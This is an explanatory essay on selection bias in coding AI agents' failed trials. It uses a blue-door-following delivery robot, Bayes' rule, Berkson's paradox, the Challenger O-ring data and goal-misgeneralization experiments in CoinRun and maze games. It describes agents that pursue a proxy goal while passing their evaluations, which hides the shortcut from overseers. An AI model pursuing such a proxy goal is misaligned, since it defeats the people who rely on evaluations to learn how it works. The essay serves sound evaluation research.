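# Inferring how an agent works from its failed trials alone: the selection bias and how to correct it

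## What it means to infer a mechanism from failed trials

People who test AI agents often want to explain an agent's behaviour as well as score it. A common method is to collect the agent's failed attempts, decide what went wrong in each, and infer from the tally how the agent works. This method is open to selection bias because it examines only failures, which differ systematically from the full set of attempts that the conclusion is about. An agent may fail for reasons that have little to do with how it succeeds, or it may follow a single rule that succeeds in some situations and fails in others, and the failures alone do not show which.

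A hypothetical delivery robot carries parcels through office buildings. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries things out and rewards strengthen whatever worked. They rewarded the robot when a parcel ended up on the parcel shelf, which stood beside a blue door in every training building. After enough practice, the robot delivers nearly every parcel. It may be seeking the shelf, or it may be seeking the blue door and putting the parcel on whatever surface is next to it. Nobody can tell these rules apart by watching the robot in the training buildings, since both take it down the same corridors to the same spot.

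### The terms

A trial is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to outcome. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word this way; reinforcement learning researchers say "episode", and people who work with language-model agents say "run" or "trajectory". After the trial, a reward function, test suite or other grader gives it an outcome label, pass or fail. The robot's label depends only on whether the parcel is on the shelf, and doesn't record the rule the robot followed.

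The robot's policy is the neural network that turns its camera images into movements. The robot's mechanism is the process that produces its behaviour, and a description of it can be as coarse as "follows the blue door". Such a description does not imply that the robot wants anything, or even that it represents a door internally. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses "goal" in this limited sense, to mean a task that a model's behaviour performs well, and notes that several goals can fit the same behaviour in a given setting.

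A delivery is in-distribution when its conditions come from the same range as the conditions in the robot's training. The corridors and parcels may be new, but the shelf is still beside a blue door. If somebody moves the shelf across the lobby, the delivery falls outside that range.

A shortcut is a rule that gives the right result only while some cue happens to coincide with the intended goal, such as "go to the blue door", where the door is the cue. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. For anyone who studies failed trials, the good benchmark results are at least as important as the failure to transfer, because they mean that a shortcut usually succeeds. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes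 Easier*, describe the same pattern in robots that act on spoken-style instructions and camera images. The robots have high success rates in-distribution, but follow the visual cue as soon as it conflicts with the instruction.

### Going to the wrong place, and going nowhere

Suppose the building's managers repaint, and the only blue door is now at the end of the east wing, while the shelf stays where it was. A robot that navigates by the blue door drives east, steers round the chairs, lets a person pass, stops at the door and sets the parcel on the floor, so the delivery fails even though the driving is faultless. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure in simulation. Three robot policies were told to put a spoon on a towel, and all three consistently went to pick up a coke, a task from a different part of their training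 data.

A robot that has lost direction instead circles a pillar, shuffles back and forth in a doorway, or stops in the corridor until its time runs out. It makes progress towards neither the shelf nor the door. Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. With its view flipped upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. When its partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed skilfully and lost reward all the way. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make the same distinction in CoinRun, a video game in which their agent could fail either by dying or getting stuck, or by running past the coin to the end of the level.

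The distinction is clear enough in these cases, but it can be hard to apply to a particular trial. Suppose the repainted door is behind a locked gate, and the robot heads for the door, meets the gate and nudges it until time runs out. A reader who sees only the last few minutes will write "stuck", although the shortcut brought the robot to the gate. The end of a trial is a poor guide to what governed it. *OpenFrontier* (2026), a work on robots that search for objects, has a mild version of this problem. It separates robots that got stuck from robots that ran out of steps, though both kinds of trial end with the step budget gone.

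Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) draw a similar but not identical distinction in *The Hot Mess of AI*, between consistently pursuing a wrong goal and taking nonsensical actions that further no goal. They measure it by running a model on the same task many times and calculating how much of its error varies from run to run. A robot that circles the same pillar on every attempt would score as highly consistent on such a measure, even though it has lost direction.

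### How evaluators code failures

Failure coding is the practice of assigning each failed trial to a category meant to explain why it failed. An evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks, keeps the trials labeled as failures and sets the others aside. A reader then goes through the record of each failed trial, writes a short note on what went wrong, and groups similar notes into categories. Once new trials stop producing new kinds of notes, the reader finalizes the category definitions, uses them to recode all the failures, and counts the failures in each category. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, give practitioners much the same procedure, using the qualitative research terms "open coding" for writing the notes and "axial coding" for grouping them.

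The result is a list of categories, each with its share of the failures. *AnyImageNav* (2026), for example, sorts 174 failed searches by a navigation agent into five categories, with 19.5 percent under "agent stuck" and 15 percent under stopping too early at a place that only resembles the goal. For the delivery robot, the most common category might be "stuck or circling", followed by "dropped parcel" and then, far behind, "wrong location".

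Papers differ in how they label failed trials, and some of these differences change what a share means. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives each failed trial exactly one label, for the first error from which the agent did not recover, so its shares are fractions of failed trials. *UniACE* (2026) uses a language model that may attach several labels to one trial, so its shares are fractions of labels. The model classifies only the unsuccessful runs. A set of trials chosen because they failed, with no successes for comparison, is a failure-only sample.

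Failure coding does not have to start from failed trials alone. Husain and Shankar recommend gathering representative records, and Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read a random sample of 900 trials, passes included. Even so, a reader whose job is to note problems will have little to write about a trial that succeeded.

Evaluators have good reason to concentrate on failures, because reading trials is slow and an agent that works well fails rarely. *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (2025) reports 880 successes and 120 failures, and sorts only the failures by cause. In *AgenticJevNav*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 44 successes and 16 failures in 60 simulated trials. Barke and colleagues ran 115 retail customer-service tasks and analysed the 39 that failed. Each record took about 20 minutes, so the failures took roughly 13 hours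 of one person's reading, and the 76 successes would have taken another 25. On hard tasks, though, failures can outnumber successes, and reading only the failures then saves less time. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, ended up with 1,184 failed trials and 610 successful ones on a hard benchmark of command-line tasks.

Failures also need fixing in a way that successes don't seem to. A customer whose parcel is missing will complain, and a developer with a ranked list of failure categories knows what to fix first. Anthropic advises teams to build their first evaluation from 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures.

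Failures also seem more informative than successes. Successful deliveries look much alike, while a failed one departs from the plan at a point the reader can find and describe. Roig argues that for companies deploying agents, knowing how an agent fails often matters more than knowing how often it succeeds, since a score of 75 percent doesn't show what happens in the other 25 percent of trials. That argument is fair for a repair team asking what broke but weaker for someone asking how the agent works, and people tend to use the same table of shares to answer both questions.

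### Three claims about a mechanism

Evaluators use failure shares to support claims that a mechanism exists, that it is common, and that it causes failures, but each claim needs its own evidence.

The claim that the robot sometimes follows the blue door is an existence claim. A few failed trials can support it well if they come from a building where the shelf and the door are in different places. Such trials are diagnostic, meaning that two candidate mechanisms would produce different behaviour in them. Gerigk and colleagues construct diagnostic trials by pairing the instruction for one task with the visual cue that accompanied another in training. If the robot drives straight to the door in several of these trials, it is hard to maintain that it only seeks the shelf. The absence of such failures is much weaker evidence against the claim, because an evaluator who tests the robot only in buildings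 like the training ones could read many failures without ever seeing the door rule produce a wrong delivery.

"The robot usually follows the blue door" is a claim about a base rate, which is how often a feature or mechanism occurs across all trials, whatever their outcome. A share of failures doesn't measure this, because its denominator excludes successful trials. Zhao and colleagues attribute 30.7 percent of their failed trials to a false premise, an unverified assumption on which the agent acted, and call this the "single most common failure mechanism". The phrase is acceptable as a description of the failures, but concluding that these agents commonly act on false premises would also require a count from the successful trials.

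The causal claim that the robot fails because it follows the door implies that the delivery would have succeeded if the robot had followed something else. Coders seldom test this. Instead, they read the record in hindsight and judge which step was decisive. *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* finds that most failures involved a mistaken object detection and concludes that perception plays a crucial role in overall performance. Zhao and colleagues call errors in the use of available information the "dominant cause of failure". Both readings may well be right, but Zhao and colleagues also found that 71 percent of successful trials contained at least one error from which the agent recovered, so the presence of an error in a failed trial does not establish that the error caused the failure.

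High agreement between coders does not establish the mechanism either. Barke and colleagues report a mean kappa of 0.89 between pairs of annotators, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Their annotators evidently understood the categories in the same way, but two careful readers can agree that the robot at the locked gate is "stuck" without knowing what mechanism produced its behavior.

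For the robot, whether the door rule "causes failure" also depends on which buildings we mean. Following the door causes its failures in the repainted building and its successes everywhere else.

### The successes that nobody has read

Suppose the robot is back in ordinary service, in buildings where the shelf stands beside a blue door, and that it does follow the door. The rule works there, so most trials pass, and nobody reads the passing trials. The few failures have other causes: a trolley blocks the corridor, a glass wall confuses the cameras, or the robot circles and gives up. An evaluator codes these failures carefully, finds that nearly all of them show loss of direction, and reports that the robot knows where the shelf is but has trouble getting there. The developers improve its obstacle avoidance. Deliveries go up, which seems to confirm the diagnosis, but the robot is still following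 the door and has no rule for finding a shelf.

Each of its deliveries was an accidental success, a trial that passes even though the agent is not pursuing the intended goal. The evaluator read the failures correctly, but the shortcut operated in the successes, which the method had excluded.

The bias can also exaggerate a mechanism. A different robot might seek the shelf nearly always but have a slight pull towards blue doors that misleads it only when a large blue door comes into view first. If it otherwise drives well, most of its failures will be parcels left beside blue doors. The evaluator will then conclude that the robot works by following doors, although it seeks the shelf in the great majority of its trials. Whether failure labels understate or exaggerate a mechanism depends on how often that mechanism leads to a pass, which the evaluator can't learn from the failures alone.

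Reading the successful trials as well is only a partial remedy. In a building where the shelf and the door are next to each other, a robot that makes a successful delivery drives to both, so the record doesn't show which one it was aiming for.

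## What failed trials can and cannot establish: the probability argument

An evaluator who reads every failed delivery and no successful one learns P(mechanism | failure), where the bar means "given". This is the share of failed trials in which a particular mechanism was at work. People easily confuse it with P(mechanism), the mechanism's base rate across all trials, or with P(failure | mechanism), the share of trials with that mechanism at work that ended in failure.

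For the delivery robot, P(mechanism | failure) answers the question "of the deliveries that failed, how many did the door rule govern?", while P(failure | mechanism) answers "when the robot follows the door, how often does the parcel go astray?" Bayes' rule connects them:

P(mechanism | failure) = P(failure | mechanism) × P(mechanism) / P(failure)

The fraction of trials in which the mechanism was at work and the delivery failed equals both P(failure | mechanism) × P(mechanism) and P(mechanism | failure) × P(failure). Setting these two expressions equal and dividing by P(failure) gives the rule.

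A failure-only sample estimates only the left-hand side. Suppose the robot fails one delivery in ten and followed the door rule in 30 percent of those failures. It might follow the rule in 3 percent of all deliveries and fail every time it does, or it might follow the rule in 60 percent and fail in one out of twenty of those. Either way, 3 of the 10 failures in every 100 deliveries involve the rule, so someone who sees only the failures finds the same 30 percent.

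Epidemiologists and economists have long worked with samples of this kind, drawn according to the outcome. Epidemiologists call this case-control or retrospective sampling, and economists call it choice-based or response-based sampling. Manski (2001), in *Nonparametric Identification under Response-Based Sampling*, treats the general problem of learning from such a sample how the probability of an outcome depends on people's characteristics. A sample taken only from people who have the outcome shows the distribution of characteristics among them, but inferring the probability of the outcome requires further information.

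Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, found the same gap in political science, where scholars had selected for success instead of failure. To explain fast economic growth in developing countries, they usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments tightly controlled labour, so the scholars concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes objected that such studies collect "only half the information needed", because they don't check whether slow-growing countries repress labour too. She scored developing countries on a four-point scale of repression and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation within East Asia, where growth was unusually high, but only 7 percent across the full set of countries, where the slope was slightly negative. This comparison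 removed the evidence scholars had offered for the theory, but Geddes did not claim to have refuted it, since other variables might be hiding a real effect.

### How far the pass rate narrows the answer

Evaluators usually know one more number, because every trial gets a pass or fail label even if nobody reads it. The overall failure rate doesn't fix the base rate of a mechanism, but it does set limits. In the example above, door-following failures make up 3 percent of all deliveries, so the base rate is at least 3 percent. Another 90 percent of deliveries succeeded, and the door rule may have governed none of these or all of them. The base rate therefore lies somewhere between 3 and 93 percent. In general:

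P(failure) × P(mechanism | failure) ≤ P(mechanism) ≤ P(failure) × P(mechanism | failure) + P(success)

The distance between the two limits equals the success rate, so the more often an agent succeeds, the less its failures show about how it usually works. For an agent that fails nine trials in ten, the limits are only ten percentage points apart.

In the command-line study, Zhao and colleagues attributed 30.7 percent of failures to a false premise, which comes to about 363 trials, or 20 percent of all 1,794. The base rate of false premises across all trials is therefore 20 percent if no successful trial involved one, and 54 percent if every successful trial did. The range is this narrow only because the tasks were hard and the agents failed most trials. Had the agents passed 95 percent of their trials, with the same share of false premises among the failures, the limits would be 1.5 and 96.5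 percent. Both ranges assume that the coders' labels are correct, and coding errors would widen them.

### The likelihood ratio

To find out whether a feature has anything to do with failing, an evaluator needs to know how often it occurs in successes as well. The likelihood ratio puts the two frequencies together:

likelihood ratio = P(feature | failure) / P(feature | success)

Suppose the robot attempts 1,000 deliveries and fails 100. Its route passes a glass wall in 30 of the 100 failures and in 90 of the 900 successes. The frequencies are 30 percent and 10 percent, so the likelihood ratio is 3.

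Multiplying the odds of failure by the ratio gives the odds when the feature is known to be present. Before anybody looks at the route, the odds of failure are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. If the route has a glass wall, the odds are three times as high, 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25 percent. A direct count gives the same result, since the robot passed a glass wall in 120 deliveries and failed 30 of them.

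A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the odds of failure, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged. If 30 percent of the successful routes had also passed a glass wall, the ratio would have been 1 and passing one would not have been evidence for or against failure, yet the report on the failures would have looked the same. At least 71 percent of Zhao and colleagues' successful trials contained an error, so the likelihood ratio for "contains an error" cannot exceed 1 divided by 0.71, about 1.4, even if every failed trial contained one.

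A high ratio shows only an association. Glass walls may be common in new office towers, which may also have slippery floors, and the floors could be causing the failures. Sekhon's *Quality Meets Quantity*, which discusses Geddes's critique of case studies, ties the value of conditional probabilities to comparing counterfactuals. For the robot, the relevant counterfactual is the same delivery on the same floor with the glass covered.

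### Ten thousand deliveries

Now suppose a robot that always heads for the blue door makes 10,000 deliveries. In 200 of them (2 percent), the shelf is not beside the door. The robot gets lost in 5 percent of deliveries whatever the layout, so it gets lost in 490 deliveries where the shelf is beside the door and 10 where it is not. In the other 190 deliveries with a displaced shelf, the robot reaches the door without getting lost but leaves the parcel in the wrong place. The remaining 9,310 deliveries succeed.

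The robot took the shortcut of following the door in all 10,000 deliveries, including the 500 in which it got lost. An evaluator who codes the 690 failures finds those 500 cases of lost direction and 190 parcels at the wrong place. The shortcut then seems to account for 27.5 percent of failures, and the evaluator is likely to conclude, wrongly, that the robot mainly has trouble finding its way.

The door rule is present in every failure, as Bayes' rule requires of a mechanism with a base rate of 100 percent. Coders could recognise it in only 27.5 percent of failures, because recognising it takes both a displaced shelf and a completed drive. So failure coding does not necessarily estimate even P(mechanism | failure), because it measures how often coders apply a label, and the label can miss most of the trials in which the mechanism was at work.

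The share also depends heavily on the buildings. The robot is the same throughout the table, and only how often the door and shelf are apart changes.

| Deliveries with door and shelf apart | Successes | Lost | Wrong place | Wrong place as share of failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 9,500 | 500 | 0 | 0% |
| 2% | 9,310 | 500 | 190 | 27.5% |
| 10% | 8,550 | 500 | 950 | 65.5% |
| 90% | 950 | 500 | 8,550 | 94.5% |

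If the door and shelf are always together, the failure report shows no sign of the shortcut. If they are apart in 90 percent of deliveries, the same policy appears to do little except head for blue doors. If *s* is the share of deliveries with a displaced shelf and *g* is the rate of getting lost, the share of failures in which the robot goes to the wrong place is *s*(1 − *g*) / [*s*(1 − *g*) + *g*]. When *g* is 5 percent, the two kinds of failure are equally common at an *s* of about 5.3 percent. An evaluator who knows the mix of layouts in real service can reweight the failure counts to match it, but test sets rarely include that information.

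Better driving also changes the share of failures that are wrong-place deliveries. Suppose an update cuts the rate of getting lost from 5 percent to 1 percent, while the shelf is still displaced in 2 percent of deliveries. In 10,000 deliveries, the robot now gets lost 100 times and leaves 198 parcels at the wrong place, so wrong-place deliveries rise from 27.5 to 66 percent of failures. Their number rose by only eight, because the robot now reaches the door on trips where it used to get lost. A developer comparing the two reports might still think the update had taught the robot a shortcut.

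The shelf-seeking robot with a slight pull towards blue doors is the hardest case, because it can produce the same tallies as the door-follower by almost the opposite mechanism. Suppose it works in buildings where the door and shelf are always apart, and follows the door in 2 percent of its deliveries. Suppose it also gets lost, independently, in 5 percent. Its 10,000 deliveries produce 9,310 successes, 500 cases of lost direction and 190 parcels at the wrong place, just as the door-follower's did. The door rule has a base rate of 100 percent in the door-follower and 2 percent in this robot. An evaluator with the complete tallies, including successes, could not tell which robot had produced them without knowing where the shelves stood.

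### Faults that look like rivals

Discarding successes also distorts the apparent relation between faults. Suppose another robot's wheel slips in 20 percent of deliveries and its map is out of date in 20 percent. The two faults are independent, so the wheel slips as often with a current map as with an outdated one. Either fault makes the delivery fail, and nothing else does.

In 100 deliveries, on average, both faults occur in 4, only the wheel slips in 16, only the map is wrong in 16, and neither fault occurs in 64. The 36 deliveries with at least one fault fail. The wheel slipped in 20 of them, or 55.6 percent, which is also what Bayes' rule gives: 1 × 0.20 / 0.36. The odd result appears when the evaluator sorts the failures by the state of the map:

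| Failed deliveries | Number | Wheel slipped | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 36 | 20 | 55.6% |
| Map out of date | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Map up to date | 16 | 16 | 100% |

Among failed deliveries, the wheel always slipped when the map was good, because nothing else could have caused the failure, but it slipped only at its ordinary rate when the map was outdated, because the map alone was enough to cause failure. The correlation between the faults is therefore −0.8 among the failures, although it is zero across all deliveries. Since 32 of the 36 failures involve exactly one fault, a coder will see two nearly separate groups and may well describe them as rival failure types. An engineer might even look for a reason why an outdated map would prevent the wheel from slipping.

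Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes its classic medical form, in which researchers study only hospital patients and find negative associations between risk factors that are unrelated in the general population. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes from Genome-Wide Association Study* gives an example very similar to the robot's. If ear and throat infections are independent in the general population, then among patients at an ear, nose and throat clinic, those without an ear infection are more likely to have a throat infection, since they presumably came for some reason.

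This problem is an instance of collider bias. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* defines a collider as a variable that two other variables influence, and warns that conditioning on one can distort the association between those two variables. Failure is a collider whenever more than one thing can cause it, and analysing only the failed trials means conditioning on it. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024), in *Collider stratification bias II*, stress that the resulting associations reflect no causal relationship in any population, even the one that produced the estimates. For example, the association in the robot's failures does not mean that fixing the map would make the wheel slip more.

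The bias can also make something harmful look harmless. *A novel framework for classification of selection processes in epidemiological research* discusses smoking, an established risk factor for rheumatoid arthritis. Among people with the disease, studies have found no association between smoking and disease progression, or even an inverse one. Some researchers credit an anti-inflammatory effect of nicotine, but collider bias could also explain these findings. Patients who never smoked must have developed the disease for some other reason, and that reason may also affect how it progresses.

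The two-fault example is extreme because failures have no other cause. If a quarter of the 64 fault-free deliveries also failed, say because someone had locked the building, the wheel would have slipped in half of the 32 failures with a good map. It would still have slipped in 20 percent of the failures with a bad map, so the distortion is smaller but doesn't go away. For independent faults, it disappears only when their effects on the probability of failure multiply exactly, for instance when each fault doubles the risk and both together quadruple it. If both together raise the risk by more than that, the bias reverses and the faults seem positively correlated.

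The door-following robot's 690 failures show the same misleading pattern. The robot got lost in 10 of the 200 failures (5 percent) in buildings where the door and shelf are apart, and in all 490 failures in the other buildings. Someone who read only the failures could conclude that moving the shelf away from the door keeps the robot from getting lost, although it gets lost in 5 percent of deliveries under either layout.

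### A mechanism that is present in every trial

Reading the successes solves the two-fault problem, since the 64 deliveries without faults show that the wheel and the map are independent. But it doesn't reveal the door rule. The robot followed the door in all 690 failures and all 9,310 successes, so the rule's likelihood ratio is 100 percent divided by 100 percent, which is 1. Even perfect knowledge of the mechanism in each trial would show no difference between successes and failures.

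Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with causes that everyone shares. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, argued that if a whole population is equally exposed to a necessary cause of a disease, studies that compare sick people with healthy people will fail to detect it and will identify only what makes some individuals more susceptible than others. In Rose's example, everyone smokes twenty cigarettes a day, and researchers conclude that lung cancer is a genetic disease because genes account for who gets it.

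An evaluator who compares the robot's successes and failures likewise finds whatever varies between trials, which in ordinary buildings means things like trolleys and glass walls. If the trials include some displaced shelves, the comparison will also pick out the displacement, which occurs in 29 percent of failures and in no successes. A thoughtful evaluator may guess the door rule from this. But the comparison only identifies a condition under which the robot fails, and robots following other rules would fail under it too. For example, a robot that had memorised the shelf's usual place in each building would also fail when the shelf was moved.

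A mechanism that is merely common can look helpful. Suppose the door and shelf are always together, and a robot follows the door in 8,000 of its 10,000 deliveries and reads the signs on the walls in the other 2,000. Following the door is easy and fails 5 percent of the time, while sign-reading fails 20 percent of the time, so each method produces 400 failures. Door-following accounts for 50 percent of failures and 83 percent of successes, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.6. A developer who relied on that comparison would train the robot to read fewer signs.

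Only a diagnostic trial can distinguish the door rule from the shelf rule. The calculation is like the one for the likelihood ratio, but it compares the two rules instead of the two outcomes. We divide the probability of what the robot did under one rule by its probability under the other. When the door and shelf are together, a door-follower succeeds 95 percent of the time, and so does a shelf-seeker that drives equally well. The ratio is 1, and it is still 1 after 9,310 successes. When the shelf is moved away from the door, a door-follower still leaves the parcel at the door 95 percent of the time. If a shelf-seeker would do so by accident 1 percent of the time, one delivery to the door favours the door rule by 95 to 1. An evaluator who began with even odds should then be about 99 percent confident in the door rule. A second independent trial with the same result would raise the odds to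 9,025 to 1.

Those figures depend on one of the two rules being right. If the door stands at the end of the east wing, the robot may be driving to the end of the corridor whether or not there is a door, and the trial would not distinguish that rule from door-following. The robot may also behave differently when the door and shelf are apart than when they are together. For example, a policy might go to the shelf when the shelf is in view and to the door when it isn't. A diagnostic trial shows which way the robot went in that trial, and applying the result to the 9,310 successes requires an argument that the same rule governed them.

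### The Challenger O-rings

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up after launch, and its crew died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Rubber seals called O-rings closed the boosters' joints, and on some earlier flights the gas had burned the seals or blown past them. The forecast for the launch was 31°F. The evening before, managers and engineers from NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, spent three hours discussing whether cold would harm the seals.

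Cherry's *Challenger*, a statistics teaching sheet based on a 1989 article by Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, describes the data the participants had. They were looking at a plot of the seven earlier flights with heat damage to O-rings in the field joints, which connect the segments of the booster. Each point gave the temperature of the joint at launch and the number of damaged rings. The coldest flight, at 53°F, had three damaged rings. The next five, at 57, 58, 63, 70 and 70°F, had one each, and the warmest, at 75°F, had two. The points formed a rough U, and the participants concluded that flight history gave no evidence of a temperature effect. They had left out the flights without damage because they thought those flights contributed no information.

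The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which investigated the disaster, put the missing flights back. "Failure" here means damage to a field-joint seal, since all the earlier shuttles had come home safely. The Commission's flight-by-flight record gives these counts:

| Joint temperature at launch | Damaged | Undamaged | Share damaged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 | 100% |
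| 66°F or above | 3 | 16 | 16% |

The Commission reported damage on three of twenty warm flights. The total of twenty matches its record only if it includes a flight whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them, and the table omits that flight.

The managers looked only at the damaged flights and saw an almost even split, with four cold launches and three warm ones. That would be unremarkable if half of all launches had been cold, but only 4 of the 23 were, or 17 percent. Cold launches made up 57 percent of the damaged flights and none of the undamaged ones, so the likelihood ratio has a zero in its denominator and is infinite in this small sample. If damage were unrelated to temperature, the probability that all four of the coldest launches would be among the seven damaged flights is 35 in 8,855, or 0.4 percent. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence, because the dividing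 line at 65°F comes from the same data. The pattern is similar for air temperature. According to an extract from the Commission's report in the Los Angeles Times (1986), 4 of 21 launches at 61°F or above had damage, as did every colder launch.

A change in the leak check could also explain the damage. In early 1984 NASA raised the air pressure used to check the field joints for leaks from 50 or 100 pounds per square inch to 200, and engineers suspected that the higher pressure blew holes in the putty protecting the seals. All four cold launches came after the change, so the higher pressure, rather than the cold, might have caused their damage. Comparing only the 15 flights after the change removes that possibility. All four cold flights in that group had damage, compared with 2 of the 11 warm ones.

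Some participants had reached the right answer without the full plot. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, argued from the physical evidence that temperature mattered, and several people wanted to wait until it was warmer than 53°F, the coldest launch so far. Cherry also wonders whether the incomplete plot might have led to the right conclusion if the 75°F flight had had one damaged ring instead of two. The U shape depended on that one extra ring. Even the complete record could not show exactly what would happen at 31°F, 22 degrees colder than any previous flight, but it gave a strong reason not to launch.

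Comparing shuttle flights could reveal the effect of temperature, which varied, but not a fault that every shuttle shared. The Commission traced the seal problem to such a fault, in the design of the joint. An engineer named George Morefield gave a hint of it in March 1984, when he pointed out that the Titan rocket, whose joints had a related design, had flown more than a thousand of them without a failure. Direct evidence had come in 1977, when Thiokol filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times its firing pressure and the joint opened. Thiokol's analysis had predicted that pressure inside the booster would close the joint more tightly. Its engineers did not believe the opening would cause significant problems, and they scheduled no further tests to check.

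## Experiments on agents trained with a known shortcut

The 1977 water test was informative because Thiokol's engineers created the pressure themselves instead of waiting for a flight to produce it. Researchers can study shortcuts in a similar way. They choose a cue and a goal, build training levels in which the two always coincide, train an agent until it succeeds, and then move the two apart. Because they arranged the coincidence, they know the likely shortcut before they run any tests.

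Langosco and colleagues published the standard examples in 2022. They modified games from Procgen, a suite of simple video games. Procgen generates new levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes. Their agents were neural networks that received only the screen pixels as input and generally trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps.

### The coin at the end of the level

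In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for getting the coin. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. In the test levels, the coin could be in any accessible place, and the trained agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles on the way.

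Langosco and colleagues counted how often the agent died or got stuck in the training levels, and how often it missed the coin but reached the end in levels with randomly placed coins. Someone who coded failures from the training levels alone would have found agents that died or got stuck, but hardly any sign of a habit of running right. The delivery robot's failure report had the same gap when every shelf stood beside a blue door.

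Even on the random-coin levels, the agent's behaviour fit two rules, "go right" and "go to the end wall". A later test with a wall the agent could pass through settled the question in favour of "go right".

### Coins collected by accident

An agent that only runs right will still pick up some randomly placed coins, because they often lie in its path. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would touch a coin it couldn't see. This gives an accidental-success baseline, the pass rate expected from an agent that doesn't respond to the goal. Their agent missed the coin less often than this baseline predicts, even when all its training coins had been at the end of the level, so the coin may have had some influence on its route.

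Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. They trained ten agents from different random seeds, which set the network's starting weights and other chance elements of training, and ran 1,000 test episodes. These agents earned almost the same reward whether or not they could see the coin, which suggests that they had picked up their coins by accident. The hint of the coin's influence in the first experiment did not reappear.

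Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* by the original recipe and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them. A crude policy that picked at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got it in 55.50 percent. Without that comparison, an evaluator might conclude from the agent's score that it usually looks for the coin and sometimes fails to find it.

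The trained agent collected about 29,600 coins and the crude policy about 27,750. Most of the trained agent's successes are therefore not evidence that it seeks coins, because a policy with no information about the coin does nearly as well. The difference of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance, since the standard error with this many levels is about 0.3 points. But the trained agent had also learned to avoid monsters and lava, and an agent that survives longer will run over more coins even if it isn't seeking them. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was a plausible explanation, and when they watched the agent, they saw it continue past coins without turning back.

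One collected coin reveals little about whether an agent seeks coins. Armstrong and colleagues retrained an agent to seek the coin, and it succeeded in 71.70 percent of levels. If coin-seeking agents succeed at that rate, the calculation for diagnostic trials shows that a single success favours coin-seeking over moving right by 71.70 to 55.50, or about 1.3 to 1. For the delivery robot, one parcel left at a displaced blue door favoured the door rule by 95 to 1. Separating the cue from the goal helps less when the agent's route to the cue often passes through the goal. A recording of the route can be much more informative than the pass or fail label.

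The end of a recording can still mislead, as with the delivery robot at the locked gate. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' levels, the trained agent has reached the right-hand wall and keeps jumping against it, with the coin visible behind it. A level in their version ends only when the agent gets the coin, hits an obstacle or uses up 1,000 time steps. A coder looking at the final steps would probably write "stuck", although going right would bring the agent to that wall. In another level, the agent stays on the left, short of some monsters, and a coder would naturally write "stuck" there too.

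This study calls for caution, partly because Armstrong and colleagues were promoting their own proprietary method, ACE. It produced the coin-seeking agent after a person had specified which of two candidate goals was correct. They also describe the result as a "more than four-fold improvement" over the standard agent, but this compares how far each agent's success rate exceeds the crude policy's (16.20 points against 3.63). The success rate itself rose by about a fifth. If the crude policy's success rate had been 58 percent, the same two agents would have shown a twelve-fold improvement by this measure.

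The baseline also differs from the earlier one. The crude policy and an agent facing an invisible coin both ignore the coin, but the crude policy plays badly and the agent plays as well as usual. Only the invisible coin isolates whether the agent responds to the coin. Armstrong and colleagues note that their scores look quite different from those of 2022. They report that a researcher from the earlier study confirmed the difference in baselines and agreed that their scoring was reasonable. The success rates from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

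### Corners, keys and rare exceptions

Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in a maze where an agent had to reach a piece of cheese. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and when the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and varied the region's size. Agents trained with larger regions did better in fully random mazes, but they still used location as a cue unless the region was quite large.

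In a third game, the agent collected keys, used up one key to open each chest, and earned points only for the chests. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting another key nearly always helped. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the trial trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display at the top right of the screen, which a coder could easily mistake for loss of direction.

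Here the shortcut had never matched the goal perfectly. The reward came from a different task, and collecting keys had usually helped with that task.

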